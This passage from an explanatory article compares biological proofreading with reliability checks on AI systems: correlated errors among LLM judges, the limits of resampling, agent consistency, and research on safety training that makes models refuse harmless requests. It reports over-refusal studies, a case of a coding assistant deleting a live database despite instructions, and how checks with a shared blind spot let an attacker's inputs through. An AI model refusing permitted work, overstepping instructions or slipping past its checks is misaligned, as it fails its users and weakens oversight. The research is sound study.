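The simplified ribosome model of Koslover and colleagues shows why. At an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the model's proofreading step discards 25% of the right tRNAs, and the ribosome runs 0.42 futile cycles for each amino acid it adds. If the ribosome could keep all the right tRNAs while rejecting wrong ones as often as before, a third more right tRNAs would get through with the same number of wrong ones, and the error rate would fall to about 1 in 13,000. Futile cycles would drop to about 0.07 per amino acid, because the ribosome would discard only wrong tRNAs.

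This improvement stops once the enzyme discards hardly any correct molecules. Yang and Dill say that both the ribosome and the T7 polymerase are close to that point, and that raising the barrier further would barely help. They take this as a sign that evolution has pushed this one adjustment nearly as far as it can go.

Yu and colleagues found a strict limit on error and energy where Yang and Dill found room to improve both, because the two analyses hold different things fixed. Yu and colleagues assume that a change to the enzyme shifts the barriers for right and wrong molecules by the same amount, which is reasonable when the molecules are nearly identical and touch the same parts of the protein. Yang and Dill let the barrier for the right molecule shift on its own, which makes the enzyme better at telling the molecules apart. The difference resembles the one between changing a filter's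 threshold and building a better detector, though neither paper makes that comparison. A strict trade-off holds for a given ability to tell the molecules apart, and it is harder to say how far chemistry lets that ability improve.

Errors can also slow down copying. When a DNA polymerase adds a wrong letter, the end of the new strand sits out of position, so the next letter is hard to attach. In accurate polymerases, a single mismatch slows the next addition by a factor of 100 to 10,000, according to *Conditioning as a route to stereotyped behavior in growing populations* (2026). In UChicago News' *UChicago scientists clock a driving factor in the evolution of error correction*, the physicist Kabir Husain compares this to putting the wrong piece into a jigsaw puzzle and then struggling to fit the next one.

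Husain is one of the researchers who worked out what this stalling implies. Ravasio, Husain and colleagues (2024), in *A minimal scenario for the origin of non-equilibrium order*, write the average time to copy one letter as

t(μ) + μτ

where μ is the error rate, t(μ) is the time needed when nothing stalls, and τ is the length of a stall. Stricter proofreading increases t(μ) but reduces μτ. Suppose a stall lasts as long as copying 1,000 letters. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, stalls then take up half of all copying time, and proofreading that removes most of the errors could nearly double the speed. At 1 error in 100 million, stalls add only 0.001% to the copying time, so removing them would save almost nothing. More accuracy makes copying faster only while errors are common.

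Ravasio and colleagues simulated the evolution of a polymerase under selection for speed alone. It evolved proofreading, and its error rate fell. In published data on 213 variants of a real proofreading polymerase, with error rates spanning a 10,000-fold range, they found that the more accurate variants also tended to be faster. Speed was measured indirectly, by the number of copies of a small DNA molecule that the polymerase maintained in each cell. That number also depends on how far the polymerase gets before it detaches.

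They also explain why earlier experiments kept finding a trade-off. Most changes to a well-adapted enzyme make it worse overall, moving it away from the frontier, so two or three mutants can suggest a trade-off that a large collection wouldn't show. This is a reasonable concern about the *Salmonella* mutant but a weaker one about the hyperaccurate ribosomes, because streptomycin restored the speed of those same ribosomes by weakening their proofreading.

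### When slower proofreading makes more errors

Waiting longer does not always reduce errors, and Cui and Mehta's T-cell models show why a cell with time to spare may not reach the error floor. In these models, a receptor must gain four phosphate tags before the cell responds, and it loses them all if the molecule bound to it falls off. The body's own molecules fall off ten times as fast as foreign ones, so the four steps together can reduce the error rate to 1 in 10,000. Without proofreading, it could be no lower than about 1 in 10.

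A molecule can occasionally bind to a receptor that already has its tags and so skip the tests, much as a wrong tRNA can enter the ribosome through the exit. Many earlier models excluded such shortcuts, but Cui and Mehta gave them a small rate. The shortcuts hardly matter when tagging is reasonably fast, because many more molecules reach the end by passing every test. As tagging becomes very slow, almost no molecules get through that way, but the shortcuts continue. They therefore produce a growing share of the fully tagged receptors, and the error rate rises.

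As with the ribosome, errors become more frequent when the reactions are driven too weakly or the forward steps are too fast. Accuracy is therefore highest at intermediate speeds, with enough energy to keep the reactions going in the right direction.

Inside that range, the trade-off almost disappears. In Cui and Mehta's simulations, the average response time could vary from 100 seconds to a trillion seconds with little change in accuracy. Real T cells respond within 1 to 5 minutes. At 100 seconds, the basic model made between 1 error in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. It used about 1,000 ATP per second, a millionth of a typical cell's energy budget, so by these estimates energy hardly constrains the T cell.

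The cell must also avoid false alarms from the body's own molecules, which so vastly outnumber foreign ones that even a small chance of error for each could set one off. A more elaborate scheme called adaptive sorting uses feedback to slow the last tagging step as more molecules bind, so that the response depends on how long molecules stay bound and not on how many there are. It reached the same minimum error rate as the simpler scheme for about the same energy, but much more slowly. Within 100 seconds it could not achieve even a modest error rate. Cui and Mehta suspect that some other form of feedback would be faster.

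### Too many partners and too little to gain

The number of wrong molecules around an enzyme limits its accuracy even when it has plenty of time and fuel. In the ribosome model, the error floor is proportional to the number of wrong tRNAs for each right one. Across a whole cell, the number of improper pairings to avoid grows faster than the number of kinds of protein. If 100 kinds of protein each have one proper partner, there are 9,900 improper pairings, and with 200 kinds there are 39,800.

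Friedlander, Prizak and colleagues (2016) studied this problem, known as crosstalk, in *Intrinsic limits to gene regulation by global crosstalk*. Their subject was transcription factors, proteins that switch genes on by binding to short stretches of DNA. Each factor also binds weakly to sites that belong to other genes. If the cell makes too little of its factors, the right sites stay empty, and if it makes more, the factors also fill the wrong ones. In the simplest version of the model, the cell has M genes, of which Q should be on, and S measures how strongly a typical factor binds to a wrong site compared with its own. With the best possible amount of each factor, the share of genes in the wrong state is

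(Q/M)·[2√(S(M − Q)) − S(M − Q)]

In a hypothetical cell with 5,000 genes, half of which should be on, about 4.9% of the genes will be in the wrong state even if transcription factors bind wrong sites a million times more weakly than right ones. With 10,000 genes, the share rises to 6.8%. Because of the square root, making the factors 100 times more selective reduces the errors only about tenfold. If S(M − Q) reaches 1, the cell does no better than it would without transcription factors. The model assumes binding at equilibrium, so proofreading could lower these figures, but the cell would then have to use fuel at thousands of sites.

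Evolution sets a last limit on accuracy, separate from what an enzyme could physically achieve. The fewer errors a cell makes, the less it gains by halving them. Chance also affects which variants spread in any finite population, and it outweighs selection when a variant's advantage is smaller than about one divided by the effective population size, a measure of how many individuals contribute to later generations. The biologist Michael Lynch calls this limit the drift barrier. Beyond it, improvements no longer spread reliably, while mutations that make the enzyme slightly worse keep arising.

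Suppose that an error rate of 1 in 1,000 reduces a cell's growth by 1%, and that the loss is proportional to the error rate. Halving the rate would then recover 0.5%. In a population with an effective size of 100,000, selection could favor further halvings only until the error rate reached about 1 in 500,000. With an effective size of 100 million, it could do so until the rate reached about 1 in 500 million.

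This predicts that species with larger populations should copy their DNA more accurately. Sung, Ackerman and colleagues (2012), a group that included Lynch, reported in *Drift-barrier hypothesis and mutation-rate evolution* that mutation rates tended to be lower in species with larger effective populations and in those with more protein-coding DNA for mutations to damage.

Translation shows hints of the same thing. *Proofreading neutralizes potential error hotspots in genetic code translation by transfer RNAs* found that accuracy varied widely among the mismatches that the ribosome already rejects best. This variation suggests that a ribosome could lose some accuracy there without much harm to the bacterium, so selection would do little to prevent the loss. But drift probably isn't the main reason the ribosome's overall error rate stays well above its floor. Bacterial populations are so large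 that even small advantages can spread, and the slow growth of the hyperaccurate mutants suggests instead that the main reason is the speed lost when accuracy increases.

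## What does each further tenfold cut in errors cost?

Each further tenfold cut in errors adds about the same amount to the cost with some methods and multiplies the cost with others. Proofreading by enzymes can follow either pattern. Another check can be added at modest cost, but pushing a fixed number of checks toward their lowest possible error rate takes ever more energy. For AI systems, the pattern depends mostly on whether repeated checks make independent mistakes, and often they don't.

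### Gathering evidence until it is strong enough

An enzyme that waits longer before acting usually makes fewer mistakes, and so does a person who gathers more evidence before deciding. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) covers the simplest case of this speed-accuracy trade-off, a choice between two explanations based on independent observations. Wald's test stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, rather than after a fixed number of observations.

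Suppose that reviewers judge whether an AI model's answer is acceptable. Each verdict is right 90% of the time, whether the answer is good or bad, and the reviewers' mistakes are independent. A verdict of "bad" is then nine times as likely for a bad answer as for a good one. Opposite verdicts cancel out, so only the lead of one verdict over the other matters. If reviewing stops when one verdict leads by k, the chance of a wrong decision is

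1 / (1 + 9^k)

A lead of one vote gives an error rate of 10% with one reviewer. A lead of three gives about 1 in 730 with an average of 3.7 reviewers, and a lead of six gives about 1 in 530,000 with an average of 7.5. Each extra vote of lead cuts errors about ninefold but adds only about 1.25 reviewers on average.

In general, the average number of observations grows in proportion to ln(1/ε), where ε is the error rate. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential analysis* gives an exact formula for detecting a faint signal in continuous noise. When both kinds of error have probability ε, the average time to a decision is

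2(1 − 2ε)·ln((1 − ε)/ε)

in units that depend on the strength of the signal. An error rate of 1% takes 9.0 units, 0.1% takes 13.8, and one in a million takes 27.6. A test of fixed length needs 21.6, 38.2 and 90.4 units, because it spends as long on clear cases as on doubtful ones. In 1948 Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

The same mathematics applies in biology. According to *When natural selection should optimize speed-accuracy trade-offs*, a standard model of how people and animals choose between two options is a special case of Wald's test. *Know the Single-Receptor Sensing Limit?* applies the test to a single receptor on a cell, whose history of binding and unbinding could distinguish two concentrations of a molecule.

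### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

In the reviewer example, the vote counter never makes a mistake. In his 1952 lectures, published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, the mathematician John von Neumann asked what happens when every part can fail, including the parts that correct errors.

One remedy is to run three copies of a machine and take the majority result. If each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, at least two are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. For η = 1%, that is about 0.03%. But the part that takes the majority also fails, with some probability ε, so the error rate becomes

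ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

Repeating the procedure can't bring the error rate much below ε, the probability that the voting part fails. If ε is 8%, the error rate settles at roughly 10%, and if ε is more than a sixth, the output eventually becomes no better than a coin toss. The design also triples the number of parts for every step in the longest chain of operations, so a calculation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10^76 times as many parts.

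Von Neumann's second design replaces each wire with a bundle of wires that all carry the same signal. The machine reads a bundle as "yes" if at least 93% of its wires are on and as "no" if at most 7% are. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. After each operation, an extra stage combines wires from random places in the bundle and pushes them toward the majority, so that errors don't build up. With parts that fail 0.5% of the time, von Neumann calculated these results:

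| Wires per bundle | Probability of malfunction |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7% |
| 2,000 | 0.26% |
| 3,000 | 0.025% |
| 5,000 | 4 in a million |
| 10,000 | 1.6 in 10 billion |

Each tenfold cut in errors takes roughly 1,000 to 1,200 more wires, so the number of wires again grows logarithmically, but the bundle must be very large to begin with. A bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions more often than a single part does. For a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes to run eight hours between errors, each bundle would need about 14,000 wires. Adding 25% more wires would then make the computer 1,600 times as reliable. If the parts fail more than 1.07% of the time, though, no bundle is large enough to make the computer reliable.

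These figures assume that parts fail at random, at a constant rate and independently of past inputs, an assumption von Neumann called unrealistic. Mixing the wires at random helps keep errors independent. Without it, wires that carried errors at the same time could stay grouped together, and the errors could persist.

### When each cut multiplies the cost

Suppose instead that a system's failure rate follows a power law, meaning that it is proportional to C^(−a), where C is the amount of computing and a is a fixed exponent. Each tenfold cut in failures then requires 10^(1/a) times as much computing, which is 100 times for a = 0.5 and ten billion times for a = 0.1. The table compares these two exponents, chosen for illustration, with independent checks that each let through a tenth of the failures. All three columns start from one unit of computing at a failure rate of 1 in 10.

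| Failure rate | Independent checks | Power law, a = 0.5 | Power law, a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 2 | 100 | 10^10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 10,000 | 10^20 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6 | 10^10 | 10^50 |

The typical error in an average of independent measurements shrinks with the square root of their number (a power law with an exponent of 0.5), so each tenfold cut in error takes 100 times as many measurements. Enzyme proofreading also follows a power law near its error floor. According to Chiuchiu and colleagues' formula, an enzyme with five intermediate states needs 10,000 times as much energy per product for each tenfold cut in the error above the floor.

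A power law can even arise from checks whose mistakes look independent. Suppose that each check has a fixed probability q of missing a particular bad output, and that q differs from one output to the next. For any single output, the probability that n checks all miss it is q^n, which falls quickly. But if the values of q are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average over all outputs is

1 / (n + 1)

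A single check misses half of the bad outputs. If all bad outputs were equally hard to catch, ten such checks would let through about 1 in 1,000, and twenty about 1 in a million. With the uneven mixture, ten checks let through 1 in 11, and reaching 1 in a million takes 999,999 checks. The first checks catch the easy cases, so those that remain are mostly ones that every check is likely to miss.

### Six checks and a blind spot

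In the extreme case, some bad outputs are invisible to every check. Suppose each check misses 10% of bad outputs and discards 2% of good ones. The table compares independent checks with checks that share a blind spot covering 1% of bad outputs. Each check still misses 10% overall in both cases.

| Number of checks | Bad outputs missed, independent checks | Bad outputs missed, shared blind spot | Good outputs discarded |
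|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% | 6% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 1.00006% | 11% |

Six independent checks let through one bad output in a million and lose about 11% of the good ones. With the blind spot, six checks let through 10,000 times as many bad outputs and lose just as many good ones. In this case, the last three checks catch almost no additional bad outputs but still discard good ones.

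A small test would hardly reveal the difference. If a developer tried two checks on 100 bad outputs, both checks would be expected to miss one output if they were independent, and about two if they shared the blind spot.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong had picked the same wrong answer. In a dataset of 71 models and 14,042 questions, they agreed 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another, of 349 models and 12,032 questions, they agreed 42% of the time, against 13% at random.

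Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, picked the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so models would be expected to share more errors than they would by guessing randomly. A mistake in the answer key would also make two good models look wrong in the same way, which might explain part of the pattern among accurate models. Still, the shared errors affected grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, weaker models scored too high because the mistakes they shared with that model counted as correct.

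The benefit of stacking checks depends on how often they all fail together. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 models all gave wrong answers to the same 160 questions in a set of more than 12,000, or about 1.3%. Even if every model had missed half the questions, all 37 would have been wrong on only about one question in 137 billion if their errors were independent. The models didn't always choose the same wrong answer, so disagreement could have flagged some of these failures.

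There is a simple formula for how much correlation weakens a panel of judges. If the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ, averaging n verdicts gives the same precision as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.4, nine judges are worth about two, and no number of judges is worth more than 2.5.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that when judges share blind spots, adding more of them can make a wrong answer more likely to pass. This is because majority voting strengthens the more common view, even when it is mistaken. For example, if every judge has a 60% chance of accepting a certain wrong answer, a majority of nine judges will accept it 73% of the time.

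### Trying again until an answer passes

If a model can try again, a check can help it find a good answer as well as discard bad ones. In programming, for example, a model can keep writing solutions until one passes a set of automatic tests. But every new attempt also gives a wrong solution another chance to pass, so some levels of accuracy may be out of reach however much computing is used.

If a model solves a problem correctly in 20% of attempts, and the tests pass every correct solution and 5% of wrong ones, then out of 100 attempts, 20 correct solutions and 4 wrong ones will pass. One sixth of the accepted solutions are wrong, and making more attempts doesn't change that fraction. A stronger model that gets 90% right on the first attempt has a lower error rate, 10%, without any tests.

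Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this ceiling in real models. They generated at least 200 solutions per task on one set of programming problems and 50 per task on another. They accepted the solutions that passed the original tests, then checked those against a much larger set of hidden tests to see which were correct. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted solutions that failed the hidden tests. Even with unlimited attempts, some models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the comparison.

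They also scored each model on the first set, awarding a point for every correct solution and subtracting points for every wrong one that passed. With this scoring, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. Problems that take many attempts are usually hard, so a solution that finally passes is more likely to be wrong. When a wrong solution lost more points than a correct one earned, a weak model could score best by making no attempts.

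These models are now old, but the argument applies to any check that sometimes accepts a wrong answer. It doesn't apply to a program that verifies formal mathematical proofs, which accepts only correct proofs, so more attempts can only help.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* also reports that wrong outputs from stronger models pass fixed checks more often. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding, since a stronger model makes fewer mistakes overall but the remaining ones may be subtler. The paper therefore recommends remeasuring a check's error rates whenever the model that produces the outputs changes.

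### A million steps without an error

Voting can work very well on a suitable task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that made an error once in 1,000 moves would almost certainly fail within the first 10,000.

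They gave each move to a separate run of a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, along with the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move. The software collected answers until one led by three votes, which is Wald's rule again. If a single answer is right with probability p and only one wrong answer competes with it, a required lead of k picks the right one with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

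With p = 0.999, a lead of two would give about a 35% chance of finishing the puzzle without an error, and a lead of three would raise that to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

Voting on single moves was essential because two long sequences of moves would rarely have matched exactly. The number of runs needed to reach agreement would have grown exponentially with the length of the sequence.

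Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 random moves. No move went wrong both times, which suggested that the errors were independent. But a sample of that size would probably miss a blind spot covering one move in 50,000, or about 20 moves in the whole puzzle. In the full run, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independence predicts, and one move took 18 rounds to settle.

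The software also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. Long answers were so rare that discarding them barely changed the average error rate, but the two rules together reduced the number of moves on which both early votes were wrong. The rules worked because bad formatting and unusual length were signs of confusion, which provided information that the votes did not.

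Voting is harder to apply to most real tasks than to the puzzle, where each move had one correct answer in a fixed format and the model already had the strategy. In open-ended work, votes are harder to compare. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) finds that the voting scheme has a structure similar to that of error-correcting codes, but its main theory excludes general debate between language models because a debater can be both persuasive and wrong.

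### Have agents become more reliable?

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails at random or always on the same tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) measured this for 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents made five attempts at each of 165 general research tasks, which involved browsing the web and handling files, and 26 customer-service tasks. The researchers also reworded instructions, made tools fail, changed data formats and asked the agents how confident they were.

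They measured consistency by averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of attempts that succeed. A task the agent always or never solves scores 1, and one it solves three times out of five scores 0.04.

Over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate in customer service and very small on the research tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Newer agents estimated their average success rate more accurately, but on the research tasks they got no better at predicting which tasks they would fail.

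The overall reliability score leaves out safety, however, and rule-breaking, the measure closest to suppression, did improve. Newer models broke rules much less often in customer service, where the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Another language model judged these violations, so the figures could contain shared errors. The study also used only one software setup for each set of tasks, and another might give different results.

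Inconsistency can make an agent easier to correct. If an agent has a 60% chance of success on every task, a majority vote over five independent attempts succeeds 68% of the time, and over 101 attempts 98% of the time. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks gains nothing from voting. Rabanser and colleagues still consider the consistent agent more manageable, because developers can learn where it fails and add safeguards there.

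### What AI checks share with proofreading

Meyerson and colleagues mention biological error correction only in general terms, so any closer comparison with kinetic proofreading is an inference. Proofreading needs a signal that distinguishes right molecules from wrong ones, and AI checks usually have a similar signal for outputs. Automatic tests, judges' verdicts and even answer length can separate good outputs from bad ones better than chance. The signal can be weak, as it is for the ribosome, as long as each repeat of the test adds new information.

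An enzyme must also be able to release a wrong molecule and start again. AI systems can similarly discard and redo text that no user has seen or code that nobody has run, but an agent's actions are often harder to undo. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to. A check can prevent such a failure only if it happens before the action.

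The main weakness of AI checks is that repeated checks tend to make the same mistakes. A ribosome can test the same small energy difference twice because random thermal motion affects each test independently, so a wrong tRNA that passes the first test by luck has no better chance of passing the second. But if a model accepts a harmful answer because of something it learned in training, it will probably accept the same answer again. Sampling another verdict mainly helps with mistakes caused by randomness in the sampling.

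Repeated checks can therefore remove random failures, with each tenfold cut taking about the same number of extra checks, until shared failures make up most of what is left. Further cuts then require checks that fail on different cases. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt or using a wider variety of agents, though Kim and colleagues' results imply that a model from another company may not be different enough. Running the checks as a cascade, starting with one that needs little compute, reduces the total compute but doesn't make their errors independent, and an attacker can search for inputs that all of them miss.

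## Does teaching a model to refuse make it refuse harmless requests?

Training a model to refuse harmful requests usually makes it refuse some harmless ones too, because what it learns from one request carries over to others that it processes in a similar way. The size of this side effect varies a great deal. Researchers have often cut false refusals by more than half by changing the training data or the training objective, usually with only a small rise in compliance with harmful requests.

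### How refusal spreads

Every training step changes weights that the model uses for all requests. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, analyzed how a step on one request, x, affects the answer to another, x′. For small steps,

change in log-probabilities for x′ ≈ −η·A(x′)·K(x′, x)·G(x, y)

Here y is the target answer for x, and η is the step size. G is the slope of the training loss with respect to the model's scores, and A converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. The most important term, K, compares how the scores for the two requests depend on the weights. If the same weights affect both requests in the same way, K is large, and a step that makes the model refuse x also pushes it toward refusing x′. If K is near zero, the step hardly changes the answer to x′.

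Lu and colleagues measured K for the first token of the answer, which largely determines whether the rest is a refusal. They compared 25 harmful requests, 25 harmless requests that sound harmful, and 25 ordinary requests. K between the harmful and harmful-sounding requests was high at the start of fine-tuning and stayed high, so the model was learning to refuse without learning to separate the two groups.

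Researchers fine-tuned three small open models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. After training, the two larger models responded safely to more than 90% of harmful requests, but they also refused more than 20% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. The smallest model's probability of refusing to describe how a hurricane forms temporarily rose to about 10%.

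In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied which parts of a harmful request lead a trained model to refuse harmless requests too. They had GPT-4o remove only the harmful intent from each training request, so that a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about getting documents out of it legally. They call the resulting harmless requests refusal triggers. A version of Llama-3-8B with its safeguards removed refused 3.6% of the triggers before safety training and 71% after training on a mixture of refusals and ordinary instructions. The rate fell gradually as GPT-4o reworded the triggers to resemble the originals less, reaching 45% for the loosest rewordings, as would be expected if refusal spreads to similar requests. When the model was trained on refusals alone, it refused all the triggers and 96% of the loosest rewordings.

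The wording of refusals in the training data can also affect how often a model refuses harmless requests. Most refusals in safety datasets open with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and then give a reason. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, separated the two parts. They trained base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, then tested them on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts that sound harmful, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Llama-3.1-8B failed to help properly with 61% of these prompts after training on the phrase and the reason together, but with only 29% after training on the reason alone. Removing the phrase left compliance with harmful requests at 2% on one test set but raised it from 2% to 6% on another. Training on reasons that named the requested action reduced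 false refusals further, to 20%.

Repetition itself seems to be part of the problem. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reason, the model still failed on 56% of the XSTest prompts, although the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. They also tried adding the stock refusal only where a harmful training request contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", compliance with harmless requests about shooting fell from 88% to 72%, while compliance with requests containing "kill", "steal" or "drug" hardly changed. However, compliance with harmless requests about money fell from 60% to 42% whichever of the other words they chose, so the effect is not always limited to the chosen word.

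Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, offer a reason why repetition would do this. They looked at gradients, the directions in which training examples push the weights. Refusals resemble one another so closely that harmful examples all push in the same few directions, and their effects add up. Take a harmless request that sounds harmful, and let m be the log-probability of a refusal minus that of a helpful answer. A training step on harmful examples changes m by about

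η·(g_refuse − g_help)·ḡ

where ḡ is the average gradient of the harmful examples. The other two gradients are the ones that the harmless request would produce if its target were a refusal (g_refuse) or a helpful answer (g_help). In Llama-2-7B-Chat, ḡ was more closely aligned with g_refuse. The step therefore makes a refusal more likely, even though no training example told the model to refuse that request.

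Chen and colleagues also plotted the model's internal activity layer by layer. Harmful requests and harmless requests that sound harmful formed distinct groups at layer 13 of 32, then increasingly overlapped in later layers. The model may therefore lose the distinction before it answers. However, such plots flatten data with thousands of dimensions, so groups that overlap in the plot may still be separable in the full data.

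### Do safer models refuse more?

If refusal always spread in this way, models that refuse a larger share of harmful requests should also refuse a larger share of harmless ones. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in *OR-Bench*. XSTest had become too easy for the best models of the time, so they built a much larger test. They had one language model write harmful requests and rewrite them as harmless ones that still sounded risky. Three other models then voted on whether each result was harmless. This produced 80,000 harmless prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that several of the strongest models had refused. They added 600 harmful prompts for comparison.

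They then ranked 32 models by how many harmful prompts they refused and by how many hard harmless ones. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean the same order. The trade-off also appeared across successive versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their refusals of hard harmless prompts fell from 57% to 13%, but the last version refused only 62% of the harmful ones.

Two years later, Al Hasan and Biswas audited 21 open-weight models and found the near-zero correlation mentioned earlier (r = −0.032). They collected over 7.1 million responses to prompts from four test sets. Two language models from different companies labeled each response as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. One of the test sets, BOLD, contains prompts about people, taken from Wikipedia. Another, ToxiGen, contains machine-written statements, some hateful, about demographic groups. The table shows four contrasting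 models.

| Model | False refusals, BOLD | False refusals, XSTest | False refusals, OR-Bench | False refusals, ToxiGen | Harmful compliance, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2.8% | 4.2% | 11.1% | 17.1% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.03% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 3.3% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0% | 0% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 12.4% |
| Airavata-7B | 0.6% | 1.6% | 40.7% | 50.0% | 8.7% |

Only two of the four models seem to fit a trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Llama-3-8B is cautious and DeepSeek-R1-7B is permissive, but Qwen-2.5-7B does well on both and Airavata, a model developed for India, does badly on both.

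The two studies' results differ partly because they define safety differently. Cui and colleagues counted a model as safe when it refused a harmful prompt, so a model that refuses readily scores higher on both safety and over-refusal, which accounts for some of the correlation between them. Al Hasan and Biswas counted an answer as harmful only if its content was unsafe, so a model that answers a hateful question by correcting its premise would count as safe in their study but not in Cui and colleagues'.

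The choice of prompts probably matters too. Cui and colleagues calculated their correlation on prompts they had selected because strong models refused them, and some of those prompts may be harmful. They estimate that their voting procedure could leave up to about 1.8% harmful prompts in the collection, or some 1,400 of the 80,000. If strong models correctly refused these, many would have ended up in the hard subset, where refusing them would count as an error.

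The near-zero correlation in the audit is also fragile. If there were a trade-off, one error rate would fall as the other rose, so their correlation should be negative. The OR-Bench rates that Al Hasan and Biswas published give a correlation of about −0.38 without Airavata. With Airavata included, the correlation is about −0.32 if ranks replace raw percentages, as in Cui and colleagues' analysis. Neither figure is strong evidence of a trade-off with so few models, but Airavata, a single unusual model, hides most of the negative correlation in the raw percentages. Noise may weaken the correlation further, since the two judges' harmful-compliance rates agreed poorly (r = 0.36), although their false-refusal rates agreed almost perfectly (r = 0.99).

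Models from different companies differ in much more than strictness, so changing a single model gives better evidence. When Cui and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 Turbo to be safe as well as helpful, it refused about 35% more of the harmful prompts and about 55% more of the harmless ones. The same instruction made Mistral Large refuse about 20% more of the harmful prompts and only 10% more of the harmless ones. Both models answered fewer harmful prompts but refused more harmless ones, as in the training runs of Lu and colleagues, but the tradeoff was much worse for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

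### Training on the difference

Refusal spreads between requests that the model processes alike, so one remedy is to make the model process them differently before teaching it to refuse. Lu and colleagues added a training stage before the usual safety training, using 250 harmless prompts from XSTest and 500 harmful ones. This stage uses contrastive learning to make the internal activity for the two groups more different, and it adjusts only about the first half of the network. K between harmful requests and harmless ones that sound harmful dropped substantially, and so did false refusals. In Qwen2.5-7B, false refusals on OR-Bench fell from 66% to 29%, while unsafe answers to harmful prompts rose from 5% to 6%.

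The extra contrastive stage did more than the extra data alone. Adding the XSTest prompts to the ordinary safety training reduced false refusals only to 47%. On the smallest model, the contrastive stage reduced false refusals from 28% to 17% and unsafe answers from 28% to 19%. The stage also slightly lowered some scores for general ability.

Xue and colleagues changed the harmless examples instead. Developers commonly mix refusals with general instructions so that the model keeps answering harmless requests. Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 such instructions with 248 examples made from the refusal triggers, each with a helpful answer, so the training data paired nearly the same words with both refusal and help. For the Llama-3 model, refusals on the hard OR-Bench prompts fell from almost 100% to 59%, and refusals of school mathematics problems fell from 96% to 1%. A well-tuned model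 would improve less, because no developer would release a model that refuses 96% of school mathematics problems.

The reinforcement learning results are more realistic, since the model answered all the mathematics problems with either set of examples. The trigger-based examples cut refusals from 67% to 18% on a set of harmless requests that mirror harmful ones, but they also raised compliance with harmful requests in the SORRY-Bench test from 8% to 25%. Examples that resembled the triggers less closely had the opposite effect in ordinary fine-tuning, reducing harmful compliance from 8% to about 4% but raising refusals of everyday requests from 21% to between 55% and 60%. Varying the similarity largely trades harmful compliance against unnecessary refusals.

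Chen and colleagues combined contrastive learning with a change to the gradients. When the model trains on a harmless request that sounds harmful, their method removes the part of the gradient that lies along the ten main directions of the harmful examples. They applied it to released chat models, using 200 harmful requests, 200 ordinary ones and 100 harmful-sounding but harmless ones. Before this training, Llama-2-13B-Chat refused 80% of the hard OR-Bench prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 500 examples cut this to 41%, and the full method cut it to 27%. About three quarters of the improvement therefore came from the examples.

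The table collects one result from each study. The rows use different models, test prompts and starting points, so they can't rank the methods.

| Change in training | Model | False refusals | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive stage before safety training (Lu and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B | 66% → 29% | 5% → 6% |
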